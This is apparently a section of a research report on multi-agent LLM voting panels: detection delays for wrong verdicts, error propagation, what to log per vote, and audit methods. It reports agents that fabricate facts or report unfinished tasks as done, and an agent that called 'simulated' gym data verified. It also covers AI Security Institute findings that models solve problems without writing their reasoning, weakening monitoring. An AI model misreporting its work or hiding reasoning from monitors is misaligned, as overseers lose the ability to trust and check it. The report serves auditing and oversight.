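The large average difference in reasoning comes from two of the three tests, since StrategyQA shows almost none. MuSR's murder mysteries normally offer two suspects, so guessing should score about 50%, yet the consensus panels scored 28% and a single agent 26%. Unreadable or missing answers seem more likely than poor reasoning to have caused these low scores. On SQuAD 2.0, voting did better when the text contained an answer, and consensus did better when it didn't.

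The agents also talked for longer when they voted. Voting could start only after the third round and took 3.38 rounds on average, compared with 1.42 for consensus. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus helps on knowledge questions because several agents check each statement. But the agents could equally have agreed so quickly because they tend to accept whatever the previous agent wrote.

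A separate test on StrategyQA varied the discussion before a vote from one round to ten. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, apart from a jump at the tenth. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly. Having each agent draft an answer before reading the others' also raised it, by up to 3.3 points.

### Reviewers that move closer together

Nearly all of these experiments used small or older models. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) used much newer ones, including Kimi K3, to review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Up to eight models from different families scored each paper, and the study followed them through the authors' reply, a discussion and a final decision.

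In a study of eight models that reviewed papers, individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. But together the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Discussion didn't remove these shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), a news report on the study, the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but didn't match human ratings any better.

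Human ratings are a debatable standard here. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. If that holds for conference papers, some of the judgements that Wei and colleagues count as shared errors may be sound ones that the human reviewers missed.

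Newsroom America reports that nine AI decision-makers unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. This is consistent with shared errors carrying over from the reviews to the decision. But the people who made the real decisions had also read the human reviews, so some of the closer match would be expected from shared information alone.

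## How long does a wrong verdict go unnoticed?

A wrong verdict can go unnoticed for days or weeks, and some are never found. No study has measured this delay in calendar time for voting panels. In one deployed assistant built on language models, faults stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and people found about 70% of them by reading the output.

The delay before someone notices a wrong verdict has two parts, which need separate measures. Within a single run, it is the number of steps between an agent's mistake and the final answer. Across a deployment, it is the number of wrong verdicts, or days, that pass before somebody catches one. A panel that answers a question and votes immediately takes only a few steps, so nearly all of its delay comes after the verdict. The number of steps matters more when agents search, write code or hand work to one another before voting, or when further work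 builds on a verdict.

### Mistakes early in a run

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, describes an agent that tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

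Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured such delays in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. In Magentic-One, a lead agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles. For each run, an annotator recorded the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure and the "symptom", the step where the wrong output became final or the run ended.

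In those 88 runs, the mistake entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from the mistake to the symptom was 67% of the run. The median distance was 5.5 steps, the mean 17.9 and the maximum 126. Because of how the study defines a symptom, these figures measure how long a mistake stayed in the run and don't establish that anyone noticed it at the end.

| Group of runs | Number of runs | Median steps from mistake to symptom |
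|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 35 | 6 |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 | 5 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 | 8.5 |
| All Magentic-One runs | 29 | 18 |
| All CaptainAgent runs | 59 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that agents accept and report a fabricated fact within a few turns but carry a misread observation for more turns. This difference may come more from the systems than from the type of mistake. By the study's percentages, 23 of the 25 fabrications came from CaptainAgent, whose runs are short whatever the mistake, with a median of 9 steps compared with 33 for Magentic-One.

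In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the mistake appeared before the symptom. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and succeed anyway. An annotator that knows a run failed can also recognise such evidence more easily than an agent in the middle of the task.

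An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again. Four responses removed part of the error, but none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The lack of full repairs is almost guaranteed, because a mistake was recorded only if its consequences reached the final failure.

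Agents repair many other mistakes. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, including one decisive error per run. Agents later repaired 205 of the errors, while 104 persisted to the end. The paper gives these as 61.9% and 31.4%. Those percentages match a total of 331, so they apparently exclude the 50 decisive errors.

No agent wrote some of the wrong answers in the runs. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full public collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the lead agent in 21 of the 25. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a plain text search, so this result doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement.

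A language model, Claude, annotated every run, and the study reports no human check of a general sample. In the 88 runs with human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human-labeled "decisive" step 59% of the time, and at least one step earlier in 37 runs. However, the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure rather than the first mistake. The agents in these systems mostly pass work along instead of voting, so the step counts don't apply to a panel that answers and votes.

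But a wrong verdict can become an early mistake in a longer job. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on projects that grow in stages. When stages of the same task carried equal weight, agents passed the tests for new features 72.6% of the time after a successful stage and 29.0% after a failed one. Errors left over from earlier stages fully explained 47.1% of failures in later stages and partly explained another 25.9%. *TrajAudit* (2026) found that errors in the first fifth of a run were the hardest to trace afterwards.

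### How far an error spreads

An error in the question or evidence that every agent receives lowers accuracy much more than the same kind of error at one agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into six kinds of workflow, including parallel voting and debate. An error in the shared input lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on which of three Qwen models the agents used, while an error at a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

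This matters for panels like Kota's, where all three models read the same packet of web sources, so a false statement in the packet reaches all three.

Yu and colleagues also built a model, called REPA, that predicts how strongly a workflow will respond to an inserted error. They run each question twice, once normally and once with the error, and another language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. The scores cover factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance. For each agent $v$, REPA then estimates two tables of weights:

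$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v x_v^{\text{in}}$$

Here $f_v$ contains the inserted error and the changes in the messages the agent receives. $A_v$ describes how these change the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes how a changed input changes the agent's output. REPA works through the agents in order, using each predicted output as part of the next agent's input, until it reaches the final answer.

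An error in the input that all voters share affects the final answer more than an error that reaches only one voter. Suppose, as a simplification, that three voters each pass on half of any error they receive, and a final agent averages their messages. An error of size 1 in the shared input reaches the final answer with size 0.5. If only one voter receives the error, its size in the final answer is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. A real majority vote responds less smoothly than an average, because one changed vote has no effect unless the vote was close.

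Across workflows and types of error, REPA's predictions of the strength of the response had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured strength. A simpler regression that predicted the final change directly from the inserted error reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. It is therefore mainly useful for ranking workflows by how easily an error spreads through them. It doesn't estimate the probability of a wrong verdict or how long one goes unnoticed.

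The accompanying benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, has 1,500 questions in ten sets. Seven cover subjects such as photosynthesis, blockchain and the Roman Empire, and three come from existing tests that require combining several documents. Rank correlations averaged 0.81 across the sets and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The scores are a weak point. When the scoring model was checked against two stronger models, agreement was 0.87 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.60 on hallucination. The main predictions also use the other two kinds of error, for which agreement was weaker.

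### The wait for the first caught error

Once a system is in use, the wait depends on how many verdicts people review and how well they review them. Suppose reviewers check a random share $a$ of all verdicts and recognise a share $d$ of the wrong ones they see. Each wrong verdict then has probability $ad$ of being caught. The first catch is the $k$-th wrong verdict if the previous $k-1$ escaped, which gives

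$$P(K=k) = (1-ad)^{k-1}\,ad, \qquad \mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{1}{ad}$$

When reviewers check 1% of verdicts and recognise 80% of the errors they see, $ad$ is 0.008, so on average the first error they catch is the 125th wrong verdict. Half the time they catch one within the first 87 wrong verdicts, but there is a 5% chance that it takes more than 373.

To convert this into days, let the system produce $N$ verdicts a day, of which a share $e$ are wrong. The expected wait is then

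$$\frac{1}{a\,d\,e\,N}$$

With 1,000 verdicts a day and 2% of them wrong, 125 wrong verdicts accumulate in about six days. With 100 a day, they take about two months. In both cases, reviewers check about 62 verdicts to catch the first wrong one, because the expected number of reviews is $1/(de)$, which doesn't depend on the share reviewed. Reviewing a larger share therefore leads to an earlier first catch with the same expected number of reviews.

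Review eventually catches one wrong verdict, but at these rates it misses 99.2% of them. The missed ones are found only if somebody uses the caught one to search for others with the same cause, which requires records of the earlier votes.

If people review only split votes, $a$ is zero for unanimous verdicts, and review never catches a unanimous error. On Kohli's main test, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items. Reviewing all 681 would still have left 29 unanimous errors, about a tenth of the panel's mistakes. If reviewers also checked a random 1% of unanimous verdicts and recognised 80% of the errors in that sample, the panel would issue about 4,300 verdicts before they caught the first unanimous error. Reviewers may well recognise fewer than 80%, because a question that misleads nine models may also mislead a person, and a reviewer who can see that all nine agreed may hesitate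 to overrule them.

### When review misses a fault

A school test in Massachusetts shows how far practice can fall short of the formula. A computer scores the essays, and people rescore 10% of them. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a technical fault produced wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. A teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores didn't fit the essays. An administrator there raised one essay's score from zero to six out of seven. The state learned of the fault while districts were checking preliminary results and fixed it in early August.

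With a random 10% of essays under review and an 80% chance of recognising an error, reviewers should have caught the first error after about 12 wrong essays. They would have reread about 140 of the 1,400. The public account doesn't explain why the second readings didn't reveal the fault. The sample may not have been random, or it may have included few of the affected essays. Readers may also have given the right scores without anyone recognising the differences as a fault, because human and computer scores often differ a little. In the formula, $d$ therefore has to include both the chance that a reviewer sees a discrepancy and the chance that someone acts on it.

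Texas uses a design closer to the review of split votes. Its scoring program sends answers to human scorers when its confidence is low, and people also check a random sample. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the program did poorly on the low-confidence answers, as intended, and met the agency's standards on every test item in the random sample. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the rescored tests received higher scores. The district chose which tests to send back, so this isn't an error rate for the whole state. But it suggests that a program can meet its overall standards while many individual scores remain open to challenge.

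These programs score essays and don't take votes, but they resemble a panel in how their results are reviewed. People check the doubtful cases and only a minority of the confident ones.

### Faults with dates

Published accounts of faults in AI products give a rough idea of how long, in calendar time, a wrong verdict might go unnoticed, though none of the systems below is a voting panel. Some accounts give the time until someone noticed the fault, and others give the time until a repair.

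| System | Fault | Dates or duration | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of answers | August to early September 2025 | User reports |
| Claude Code | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | User reports |
| Claude Code | An instruction to write briefly lowered coding quality | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | Wider tests, during an investigation that began with user reports |
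| A personal assistant | 22 separate silent faults | 13 hours to 60 days each | A person reading the output, in about 70% of cases |
| A multi-agent system | Agents called one another in an endless loop | 11 days | Not stated |
| Massachusetts essay scoring | About 1,400 wrong scores | Noticed in mid-July 2025, resolved in early August | A teacher |

The second fault in the table is the closest to a unanimous wrong verdict. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once, after an idle hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn. It passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. These checks missed the fault partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle and two unrelated experiments made it hard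 to reproduce. Because every check overlooked the same unusual condition, their agreement was weak evidence that the change worked.

User reports can also take time to stand out. Users began reporting worse answers from Anthropic's models in early August 2025, but the company didn't open its investigation until late that month. The first reports were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

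*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the most detailed record of hidden faults in a single system, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner's messaging apps. The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, which reported no problem during most of the incidents. At one point, 67 checks had been running empty commands for months, so they could not have raised an alarm.

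In four of the 22 incidents, the model turned faulty input into a plausible story. In one, an error page from a web service ended up in stored data, and the model wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face and sent it as a routine update. A fluent false report is harder to notice than a system that stops working, because it has to be read by someone who can recognize the error.

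Wu's range of 13 hours to 60 days probably understates the longest delays. The assistant had been running for only about three months when the study ended, so no fault could have lasted much longer than that. The study also included only faults that someone had found and explained. Wu, who built and operated the system, classified the incidents with Claude's help and no independent annotators.

The evidence for the 11-day loop is much weaker. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* summarises one company's account, in which the loop cost $47,000. It also describes agents that reported success on tasks they hadn't completed, with nobody watching their output.

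Larger collections of incidents confirm that people often notice what automatic monitoring misses, but they provide less detail on how long this takes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. Users often found the incidents in which a model gave invalid output.

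In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 incidents with public evidence and classed 53% as silent, which the paper defines as discovered weeks to months later. The median time to detection was 72 hours overall, but months when the fault was in the evaluation itself. The 53% and the 72 hours are hard to reconcile, because if more than half the incidents took weeks or months to discover, the median should be weeks. The collection is also small and hand-picked, so 72 hours shouldn't be taken as typical.

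*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of agent incidents, doesn't establish how long wrong verdicts go unnoticed either. It catalogues 487 events made public between 2022 and 2026, with labels for the agent's causal role, the type of disclosure, the mechanism and the outcome. The date an event became public is a poor substitute for the date someone first noticed it, and neither shows when the fault began.

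The formula helps explain why users so often find faults first. Suppose that, besides the 1% review, each wrong verdict has a 2% chance of leading to a complaint that someone acts on. If review and complaints are independent, the chance of catching a wrong verdict rises from 0.8% to 2.8%, and the expected wait falls from 125 wrong verdicts to 36. Complaints account for most of the catches, even though 98% of wrong verdicts lead to no complaint that anyone acts on.

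Complaints also tend to come from people the error hurts, such as a student whose score is too low or a trader who loses money when a panel resolves a contract wrongly. A student whose score is too high, or a company whose accounts a panel wrongly judged compliant, has little reason to object. Errors that favor the only person who sees the verdict can therefore last much longer than the dated cases suggest.

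## What has to be logged for a wrong vote to be found later?

To find a wrong vote later, an investigator needs every agent's answers and confidence, the material each agent saw, how the software turned their replies into a verdict, and the right answer once it is known. The *vote record* stores all of this for one vote. Current logging standards describe calls to a single model fairly well, but developers have to design the vote record themselves.

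### From an investigator's questions to a record

Suppose a company complains that a panel wrongly found that its accounts broke a rule. The mistake could come from the agents, the documents they received or the program that counted the votes, and checking each requires different evidence.

| Question | What to store | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| What did each agent answer alone? | First answer and stated confidence, before any discussion | A right answer that an agent gave up; mistakes that agents share |
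| What did each agent see? | Text of all documents and tool results, with a note of missing parts; messages from other agents | A false or incomplete source; agents that followed a majority |
| Which model answered, and to what request? | Exact model version, sampling settings, full prompt, order of the options | An unnoticed model update; "different" agents that run on one model; a preference for one position in the list |
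| What did the agent write? | Unedited reply, and whether it was complete, cut off, refused or missing | "No" found inside "know"; a failed agent that counted as a vote |
| How did the software read the reply? | Answer and confidence as read, the scale, and a mark on every default or altered value | A missing confidence set to 0.5; a 1 that meant "certain" read as 1 out of 10 |
| Which votes counted? | Discarded votes and the reason for each | A threshold that removed hesitant agents |
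| What produced the verdict? | Rule, weights, tie rule, version of the voting program, total for each answer | A minority that outweighed the majority; ties that always go one way |
| Where did the final answer come from? | The agent or program that wrote it | An answer that software printed after a crash, as in some Magentic-One runs |
| What turned out to be true? | The right answer, its source, the date and the reason somebody checked | The wrong verdict itself; poor calibration |

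The system has to save each agent's first answer before discussion starts, because nobody can work it out afterwards. Five agents that end in agreement may have started 5-0 or 2-3. The system also has to save copies of the documents the agents used, not just links, because a web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

Logging each agent's unedited reply next to the program's reading of it exposes faults that can't be seen in either one alone. Romitelli's review program, for instance, changes any number outside its permitted range to the nearest limit. In a system with a range of 0 to 1, an agent that answered 6, meaning 6 out of 10, would be recorded with a confidence of 1.0. The program also passes on partial replies as they arrive, because half a reply may be the only evidence of why an agent failed. Two zeros mark a failed agent, but a working agent could also report two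 zeros, so a separate status field is safer.

### A unanimous verdict on an incomplete document

In this invented example, five agents check whether a company's 120-page annual report discloses its lease commitments. A system that stores only a summary would keep "NO, 5 of 5 agents, average confidence 0.92", which looks like a safe verdict. The full record has one column per agent:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
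|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | P-2.1 | P-2.1 | Q-5.0 | Q-5.0 | R-3.4 |
| Pages received | 1–80 | 1–80 | 1–80 | 1–80 | 1–120 |
| First answer | NO | NO | NO | NO | YES, note on page 97 |
| First confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Final reply, unedited | "NO, 0.95" | "NO, 0.95" | "NO, 0.95" | "NO, 0.90" | "NO, 0.85" |
| Final answer as read | NO | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| Final confidence as read | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
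| Reply status | complete | complete | complete | complete | complete |

The remaining fields apply to the whole vote:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Vote number and date | 20417, March 3 |
| Question | "Does the report disclose the company's lease commitments?" |
| Prompt and settings | Prompt version 14, options in the order YES, NO, temperature 0.7, confidence from 0 to 1 |
| Stored text | Full prompt, the pages each agent received and all messages, under the vote number |
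| Discussion | One round; each agent saw the others' answers and confidence, but not their reasons |
| Discarded votes, defaults, altered values | None |
| Rule | Sum of stated confidence, ties go to NO |
| Totals | NO 4.60, YES 0.00 |
| Final answer written by | Voting program, version 3.2 |
| Outcome | YES; an accountant found the note on page 97 after a complaint, April 13 |

The software had cut the document after page 80 to fit the input limits of models P and Q. Agents 1 to 4 gave a reasonable answer based on the pages they received. Only agent 5 had the page with the note. It answered correctly, then gave up its answer when it saw four others disagree.

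An immediate vote without discussion would also have returned NO, by 3.60 to 0.80, but it would have left a visible dissenter. Different weights wouldn't have addressed the fault either. The fix is to give every agent the whole document, and the page field makes it possible to list all the other votes in which the software cut a document short.

### What an average hides

Different votes can produce the same summary. Suppose a system stores "YES, average confidence 0.90" for a vote among five agents. All five may have answered YES at 0.90, or three may have answered YES at 0.84 and two NO at 0.99, since (3 × 0.84 + 2 × 0.99) / 5 is also 0.90. In the split vote, YES wins 2.52 to 1.98 if the confidences are added up, but NO wins 9.19 to 4.97 if the votes are weighted by log-odds.

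Without a record of each agent's answer to each question, nobody can test whether another voting rule would have done better on past questions, tell which agent is usually wrong, or calculate the effective number of votes, which depends on how the agents' errors correlate. Storing the head count as well would distinguish the two votes above, but it wouldn't have revealed the missing pages in the annual report.

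### Adding what turned out to be true

The correct answer is usually found after the vote, sometimes months later and in a different database. Giving each vote a permanent ID lets someone link the answer to it. The log should keep the original verdict and record the correct answer beside it. That answer should be the one that was true on the date of the vote, since the answer to a question such as who runs a company can change.

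Accuracy can be measured only if outcomes are logged alongside votes, and both calibration checks and well-founded log-odds weights need that measurement. But the outcomes that reach a system are rarely a representative sample. Suppose 20 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and complaints lead people to check 30 verdicts, 10 of them wrong. The error rate is 33% among checked verdicts and 2% overall. If the log records why each verdict was checked, checks prompted by complaints can be separated from random ones.

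The log also needs an outcome from a source other than the panel. If the panel's verdict settles a prediction market, comparing that verdict with the market's official result will show perfect accuracy, because the two are the same thing. Similarly, if agreement between agents is used as the label, a unanimous mistake is recorded as confirmed correct.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. A *span* describes one operation, such as a call to a model, and a *trace* links the spans that belong to one request. The project's conventions for generative AI standardize the field names so that different monitoring tools can read the same data.

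These conventions are unfinished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, notes that everything in the repository still had the status "Development" in early December, so names can change. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warns that after a name change, a dashboard may silently omit some data. Fngi considers the conventions for single model calls fairly mature and those for cooperation between agents still under development.

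A span for a model call can already hold several fields of a vote record, including the requested model, the model that answered, and the reason the reply ended. Greptime (2026) lists later additions, including an event for evaluation results in version 1.38, which could hold an outcome, and a span for whole workflows in version 1.41. None of these additions is a field for a voting rule, weight or margin, so developers have to add their own.

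By default, traces leave out the most useful evidence, which is the prompts, the replies and the arguments that agents pass to tools. A developer has to turn on content capture to record them. Holloran gives good reasons for this default. Prompts can contain personal data, long texts exceed the size limits of many monitoring tools, and more people may have access to those tools than to the main database. However, a team that relies on the defaults will know that five calls took place and which models answered, but not what they answered.

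Traces may also be lost to sampling, because many systems keep only a fraction of them to save money. If a system keeps a random 10% and each of five agents has its own trace, all five traces survive for one vote in 100,000. If a single trace covers the whole vote, it survives for one vote in ten. The vote record therefore belongs in permanent storage, with the trace as a supplement.

Traces are becoming easier to collect. Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export for Claude-based agents as a public beta in October 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). Other software for building agents still has to be adapted separately, which takes substantial engineering time according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether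 agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the results.

### Amazon's compliance system

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon describe a system that stores much more about how it reached a verdict. In their 2026 workshop paper, *Confidence-Aware Multi-Agent Orchestration for Evaluating Multimodal Rule Compliance*, agents checked whether product packaging met 38 rules. One agent read the catalog text and another examined the photographs. Each returned PASS, FAIL or UNCERTAIN, with evidence, a confidence level and a trace of its reasoning.

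The image agent first describes what it sees without judging it, and a separate step then applies the rule to that description alone. Logging the output of both steps lets an investigator tell whether the agent misread the photograph or misapplied the rule.

A coordinating agent combines the verdicts. If the agents agree, it accepts their answer. If they conflict and one is highly confident about something its type of data usually shows best, the coordinator accepts that agent's answer. Otherwise it asks one of them a follow-up question. It logs which of these it did and why.

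In one case, the text agent was uncertain whether a package was sealed, and the image agent answered PASS after seeing a closed top. When the coordinator asked about the other edges, the image agent changed its answer to UNCERTAIN because the photographs didn't show the bottom or front. A log of only the final answer would not have shown the earlier PASS or which views were missing.

The system was right on 89.8% of 216 products, compared with 77.3% for the image agent alone, the best alternative. The details need some caution because the published precision and recall imply 145 products in the class the system was meant to detect, but the paper gives 100 eligible products and 116 ineligible ones. Zhou and colleagues tested only accuracy, so it remains unknown whether the stored trace helps people find errors.

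Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes report high confidence in a wrong verdict, which bypasses the follow-up question. The log can't prevent this, but an investigator can use it to list every case in which the coordinator chose one confident agent's verdict over another's. Their description of the log doesn't mention later outcomes, which an investigator would need to tell which of those cases went wrong, or model versions, which would be needed to tell whether a model update was responsible.

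### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

European law will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and support monitoring of the system once it is in use, but the law doesn't prescribe a vote record.

The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The aai-institute notes in its guide to record-keeping that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other high-risk systems. A panel that grades exams could fall under the record-keeping duty, since the Act classes some uses in education as high-risk, but its provider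 would have to work out which details of a vote to log.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed it, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education and employment. For AI built into regulated products under Annex I, the date is August 2, 2028.

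### What written reasoning can't show

An agent's written reasoning may not explain its answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes these tests and reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

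In one of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. Many questions that panels vote on would take a person less than 40 minutes, so an agent may be able to answer them before it writes any justification. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did.

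The reasoning is still worth storing. When OpenAI compared ways of monitoring earlier reasoning models, monitors that read the written reasoning did far better than those given only actions and final answers. In the annual-report example, the mention of page 97 led directly to the fault. But the list of pages each agent received is stronger evidence than any agent's explanation, because the software recorded it directly.

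### Cost and privacy

Logs of short votes take little space. If each of five agents receives 10,000 words, or about 60 kilobytes, a system with 1,000 votes a day collects about 110 gigabytes a year, or about 22 if all five read the same text and it is stored once. Agents that search the web for hours produce far more. Reading the logs is harder than storing them. In discussing a security incident at OpenAI, Mills cites a researcher who said that agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

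Privacy can be the tighter limit, since a panel may read medical notes, student essays or company accounts. A system can keep the text in a restricted store and delete it after a set period, while keeping the answers, confidences, weights and a digital fingerprint of each document. Investigators can compare fingerprints to check whether two agents received the same text without seeing the text itself. After the text is deleted, they can still count errors and measure how often agents share them, but may no longer be able to find the cause. The period must therefore be longer than the usual wait for a wrong verdict to surface. In the earlier calculation, the panel that issued 100 verdicts a day took about two months on average to have its first wrong verdict caught, so deleting its text after 30 days would be too soon.

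## Which audits find confident wrong verdicts?

Checking verdicts against known answers is the only audit that reliably finds mistakes that every agent makes. Methods that compare the agents' votes or arguments work only if at least one agent disagrees. Methods that trace an error to its source need a verdict already known to be wrong. On the standard test collection, the best of them identify the exact faulty step in just under half of cases.

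### Audits with known answers

To get known answers, the operator can have people work out the answers to a random sample of past questions, or *seed* the panel's work by mixing in questions whose answers are already on file. Seeding costs less per check, and the operator can repeat the same questions after every change of model or prompt.

Seeded questions have to pass through the same software as real ones and resemble them. If the software cuts documents off after page 80, seeded questions about 20-page documents will never expose the fault. If ties always go to NO, the fault shows only on questions whose answer is YES. Agents with web search can look up how a past event turned out, so for a prediction-market panel, the operator would have to save the sources as they stood before the event.

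Plotting accuracy by vote margin is a good first step because it can expose shared errors. The table compares two panels of five agents, in which each agent is right on 70% of questions. In the first panel, the agents err independently. In the second, a misconception makes all five agents wrong on the same 20% of questions, and on the rest each agent is independently right 87.5% of the time.

| Vote | Independent errors: share of verdicts | Independent errors: verdicts that are right | Shared misconception: share of verdicts | Shared misconception: verdicts that are right |
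|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 17% | 98.6% | 61% | 67% |
| 4-1 | 39% | 92.7% | 29% | 99.7% |
| 3-2 | 44% | 70% | 10% | 87.5% |

On the second panel, unanimous verdicts are the least reliable. Real panels are unlikely to show such a clean reversal, but if their unanimous verdicts are barely more accurate than their 4-1 verdicts, that is a sign of the same problem.

A plot of accuracy by stated confidence works similarly. It needs a separate line for each agent because models use the confidence scale differently. In Kota's prediction-market study, about 12 of the 559 unanimous verdicts with high average confidence were wrong.

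How many checks are enough depends on how low an error rate the auditor wants to establish. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts and find no error. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of that result is $(1-e)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$e = 1-0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. A handy approximation for $n$ checks without an error is $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean checks. If the 200 checks turn up two errors, the rate could be as high as 3.1%.

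The calculation assumes that the checkers recognize every error. If they recognize 80%, the limit rises from 1.5% to 1.9%. The sample also has to come only from unanimous verdicts. About a third of the verdicts by Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, so 200 checks spread over all verdicts would include only about 64 unanimous ones, and if those contained no errors, the limit would be 4.6%. Higher error rates take fewer checks to detect. At the 9.1% error rate that Kohli found among unanimous verdicts, 32 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

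Someone should read the unanimous errors that the audit finds to identify their causes. An error may come from an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key or a tendency that the models share, and each needs a different fix.

The same answers also give the error correlation between agents. If agents $i$ and $j$ are wrong on shares $f_i$ and $f_j$ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share $f_{ij}$, then

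$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}-f_i f_j}{\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)\,f_j(1-f_j)}}$$

Suppose two agents each miss 60 of 200 seeded questions, and 35 of those questions are missed by both. If their errors were independent, they would share about 18 misses. The correlation between their errors is (0.175 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.40. If every pair on a panel of five has this correlation, the panel's effective number of votes is about 1.9.

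### Audits without known answers

When nobody knows the right answers, the easiest audit is to look for disagreement, either within the panel or between the panel and a model outside it. This narrows the search, but it can't find a mistake that all the models make, and a split doesn't show which side is right.

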